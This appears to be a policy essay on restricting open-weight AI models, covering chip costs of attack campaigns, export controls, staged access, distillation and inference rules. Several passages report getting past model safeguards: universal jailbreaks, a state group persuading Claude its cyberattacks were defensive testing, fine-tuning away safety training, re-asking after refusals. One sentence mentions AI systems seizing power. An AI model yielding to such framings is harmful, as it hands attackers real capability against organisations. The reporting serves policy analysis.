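An attacker with thousands of targets needs many chips. AISI estimates that one GLM-5.2 run on its simulated network costs $46, which would buy 23 chip-hours at $2 each. The $1.19 for a DeepSeek V4-Pro run would buy 0.6. The next table assumes each run needs that much chip time and shows how many chips would finish a campaign in 30 days. The minimum is one eight-chip server, because the model has to fit in memory.

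| Targets | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 chips, for about 3 hours | 8 chips, for under 5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 32 chips | 8 chips |
| 100,000 | 3,200 chips | 83 chips |

If a government tracked every group of more than 100 chips, it might notice the largest GLM-5.2 campaign. But separate runs don't have to share a site, so the attacker could spread them over 400 servers in different places. The government would miss the DeepSeek campaign and any attacker with a single target.

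Raising chip prices would also deter large campaigns more than single runs. At ten times the price, the largest campaign on GLM-5.2 would cost $46 million instead of $4.6 million, which few criminal groups could pay. A single run would cost $460 instead of $46, and someone who expects to steal thousands of dollars would still pay it.

The effect also wears off. If the chip time per task falls 5× a year, the 3,200-chip campaign would need 640 chips after one year and about 130 after two. The same decline would cancel out a tenfold rise in price in 17 months. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the broader point that better algorithms and serving methods let models run on more kinds of devices with less computing power.

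Export controls were slow to cover inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that American rules aimed mainly at training hardware and still let Chinese companies buy chips that run models well, such as Nvidia's H20. Restricting those chips raises costs for companies with many customers. It should also slow training, because most of the compute in reinforcement learning is inference, used to generate attempts. Slowing training probably does more to limit the spread of dangerous abilities, since it affects the developers who publish weights.

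Smuggling weakens the controls further. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, more than enough for the largest campaign in the table.

Higher inference costs also hurt defenders, perhaps more than attackers. A software company that wants to search all its code for flaws needs a lot of inference, while an attacker may need to find only one flaw.

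Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes building the control into the chips. They would produce a verifiable record of what they run, a function called attestation, and would limit any work without such a record. This could reach people who run downloaded models on their own machines, but it would need an international body somewhat like the nuclear inspectorate. Gomes acknowledges problems with older hardware and civil liberties. Chips already in use lack the function and could go on running today's open models for years.

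### Monitoring and staged access

The developer of a closed model can make misuse harder by refusing requests and closing accounts. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and hazardous biology tasks it was given by the safety organisation SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

Users still get past these safeguards. When another group, Far.ai, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, it turned up hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics. A company that knows of a jailbreak can fix it on its own servers, but not in copies that people have downloaded.

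Monitoring often detects misuse only after some harm has happened. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The group had convinced Claude that the work was defensive security testing, and the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in attacks on about thirty organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded.

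Under staged access, a developer first gives a model to selected users, usually defenders, and opens it to the public later or never. Before a public release, people outside the group can't rent the model at any price. This also seems to discourage copying, since Anthropic saw no attempts to distill the models it had kept from the public. Staged access no longer limits who can get the capabilities once another developer publishes an equally capable model.

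President Trump set up a government version in June with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber abilities instead of a compute threshold. The order bars reading these provisions as creating a mandatory licence.

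Ten days later, the Commerce Department took a much harsher step and told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Fable was on public sale in July, but the episode gave other countries a reason to want models that nobody can switch off.

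### Stopping copies and thefts

Measures against distillation raise the cost of acquiring capabilities for companies that want to catch up cheaply. According to Zhou, Anthropic introduced several in October 2026. One, called preserved thinking, limits users' ability to edit a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also strengthened the separation between its older and newer models.

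Limits on each account don't achieve much by themselves. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, or some 670 each, which a busy programmer could plausibly send. At 10,000 tokens an exchange, about 600 such accounts could produce the 4 billion tokens used to train DeepSeek's student models. Even if Anthropic closed nine in ten accounts before they produced anything, a copier would need to open only about 6,000, a quarter of the number Anthropic found.

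Higher prices would deter small copiers more than large ones. A tenfold increase would raise the price of 4 billion tokens of answers from $40,000 to $400,000. A company that spends $13 million on a training run could easily pay that, but a criminal group with $1 million would have to spend 40 percent of its money. No later measure can recover answers that copiers have already collected.

The US government has discussed penalties more than it has imposed them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which would bar them from getting American technology without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, and politicians discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

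Any policy on distillation has to separate copying a rival's model from ordinary engineering. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a Microsoft open letter signed by more than 270 companies and organisations, describes distillation as a common way to improve and test models. It accepts that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern and calls for narrow legal and commercial remedies. Copying and ordinary engineering involve much the same requests to a developer's model, so the difference often lies in who sends them and what they do with the answers.

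One way to make model weights harder to steal is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. At one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte file would take nearly 12 days, which gives the company time to notice. Security matters most in the months before an open model matches the protected model's capabilities, because after that a thief gains little that isn't already publicly available.

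### Rules that count inference

Most AI rules judge a model by its training compute or by tests at a single setting. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, shows the problem with DeepSeek-R1. It took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is about a third of the European threshold, yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Caparelli Piochi proposes three additions to the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act:

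- Providers would declare the largest amount of reasoning that a user can request in one call.
- They would test for dangerous abilities at that maximum.
- They would keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses, which auditors could request.

The second proposal is the most useful, because it would reveal abilities that are still expensive to use. But an agent can make thousands of calls, so a limit on each call doesn't limit the total tokens it uses. At an assumed 32,000 tokens a call, a 100-million-token network run takes more than 3,000 calls. The tests should therefore set a budget for the whole task.

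Caparelli Piochi also warns that the total inference of agents can far exceed a model's training compute. This is true of all customers' use combined, but a single attack uses far less. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so by the 2N rule a 100-million-token run takes about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. It would take more than 470,000 such runs to equal R1's training compute. A rule based on total inference could therefore catch a large service but would not detect a single attacker.

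All three proposals work best when the provider controls the servers. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that publishers of open weights could only disclose the information in a model's documentation, since users set their own limits, and that the proposals don't cover distillation.

### Conditions on open release

Governments could instead require developers to meet conditions before they publish weights, since publication makes a model's abilities freely available to everyone. The rule would apply only in countries that adopt it.

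A requirement to add safeguards would accomplish little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this to the open Llama 2 and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, to a closed model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. A useful condition would therefore have to depend on what the model can do without safeguards, which would mean withholding some models.

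The United States has no such condition. The executive order's text neither covers nor exempts open models. The exemption is in a framework that officials wrote later, which the White House hasn't published. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it defines a covered model as closed-source and that nothing in it restricts open models after release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). A day later, Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering adding open models. In mid-October the framework was still secret and its coverage unclear, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

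The scheme reviews American closed models, which their developers can monitor and withdraw, but leaves out open models, which nobody can recall. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Extending the scheme to open models would help only if their developers volunteered, and Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

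Members of both parties in Congress have repeatedly proposed requiring licences for open release and granting them only to low-risk frontier models (AI Frontiers, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*). According to the article, which opposes the idea, such bills would make it a crime to upload or even download an unlicensed open model. Industry groups are lobbying against these restrictions. On December 2 the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

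### The case for leaving open weights alone

The strongest economic argument for open models is competition. Companies that can download a model don't have to pay a frontier developer's prices for every task or depend on one supplier, and the companies that host open models also compete with each other. The industry letter relies heavily on this point. Many signatories also profit from open models because they sell chips, hosting, or software that uses the models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign, although OpenAI and Google did.

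Researchers also need open weights. AISI's transparency team uses them for safety research that is impossible through an API. Much of this research can use older models, so it is a better argument for publishing some strong models than for publishing the strongest ones.

The letter's signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. This argument is persuasive for companies with good security teams, but less so for hospitals, which adapt slowly.

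Many countries care more about independence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the graphics chips that AI needs. A country without its own frontier developer can adapt a downloaded model to its own language and laws, and nobody can revoke it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as one hedge among several, including negotiated guarantees of access and shared regional computing. Restrictions could also push users towards smuggled chips and services that authorities don't monitor.

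Enforcement is the weakest part of the case for restriction. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who downloads them, which would end open access but do little about domestic misuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* that a US ban on Chinese models would also do little to stop criminals, since people who want to cause harm are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

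Amodei does not want a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous abilities a public good. Anthropic argues that governments should keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei doubts that defence will always keep up with attackers, because a strong model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting a population would take years.

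*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) instead proposes that the United States compete with the Chinese models by making safer open-weight models a national priority. Better American models could win over ordinary users and businesses, but an attacker would still pick whichever model was most useful and least restricted.

### Using the lag to prepare

If open models will match a closed model's dangerous ability within months, governments and companies can use those months to reduce the danger. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in 2023 that leading developers should use their early access to build defences. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and AISI calls it preparation time. Toner prefers using this time well to trying to keep the ability from spreading at all. Astral Codex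 Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies the idea to AI systems that might try to seize power themselves, and expresses the hope that trustworthy closed models would have about six months to warn people about dangerous open ones.

Four to seven months is enough for some defences. Suppose a closed model finds a serious flaw in software that 100,000 organisations use. The developer releases a fix after two months, and each month half of the organisations still without the fix install it. The next table shows how many are still exposed when an open model that can exploit the flaw arrives.

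| | Open model arrives after 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fix takes two months, half install each month | 25,000 | 3,100 |
| Fix takes one month, half install each month | 12,500 | 1,600 |
| Fix takes two months, half install every two weeks or so | 6,300 | 100 |

In the first row, three extra months protect nearly 22,000 organisations. Doubling the speed of installation helps more than halving the time needed to write the fix. The numbers are invented. Real organisations would do worse in the later months, because some run old equipment that they never update.

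In 2026, 129 days passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3. Software developers would have had to fix about 78 vulnerabilities a day over that period to repair 10,000 of those that defenders found with Mythos Preview. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that models already find flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

President Trump responded eight weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement by signing the executive order, which gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. Even if they met the deadline, the clearinghouse had only about six weeks to work before GLM-5.3 appeared. The next dangerous ability will also arrive with little notice, so institutions like this need to exist before a model shows it.

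Even after organisations clear the backlog, every new fix gives attackers clues about the flaw it repairs, and GLM-5.3's fastest Firefox exploit took 12 hours. If half of the organisations still without a fix install it each month, about 95 percent are still exposed after two days. To protect half of them within two days, organisations would have to install fixes fifteen times as fast, which in practice means automatic updates. Many can turn those on within a few months, but hospitals and factories often have to test an update before installing it on their equipment.

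Biological defences mostly take longer. Even the first Covid-19 vaccine in the United States was authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and distributing it took longer. Screening is quicker to expand. Many companies that make DNA to order already check each order for known dangerous sequences, and a government could require the rest to do the same. Screening makes materials harder to get whichever model an attacker uses, and it still works after the weights are public. Passing a law and checking that every supplier obeys it would probably still take longer than seven months, so governments would have to start before any model showed the ability.
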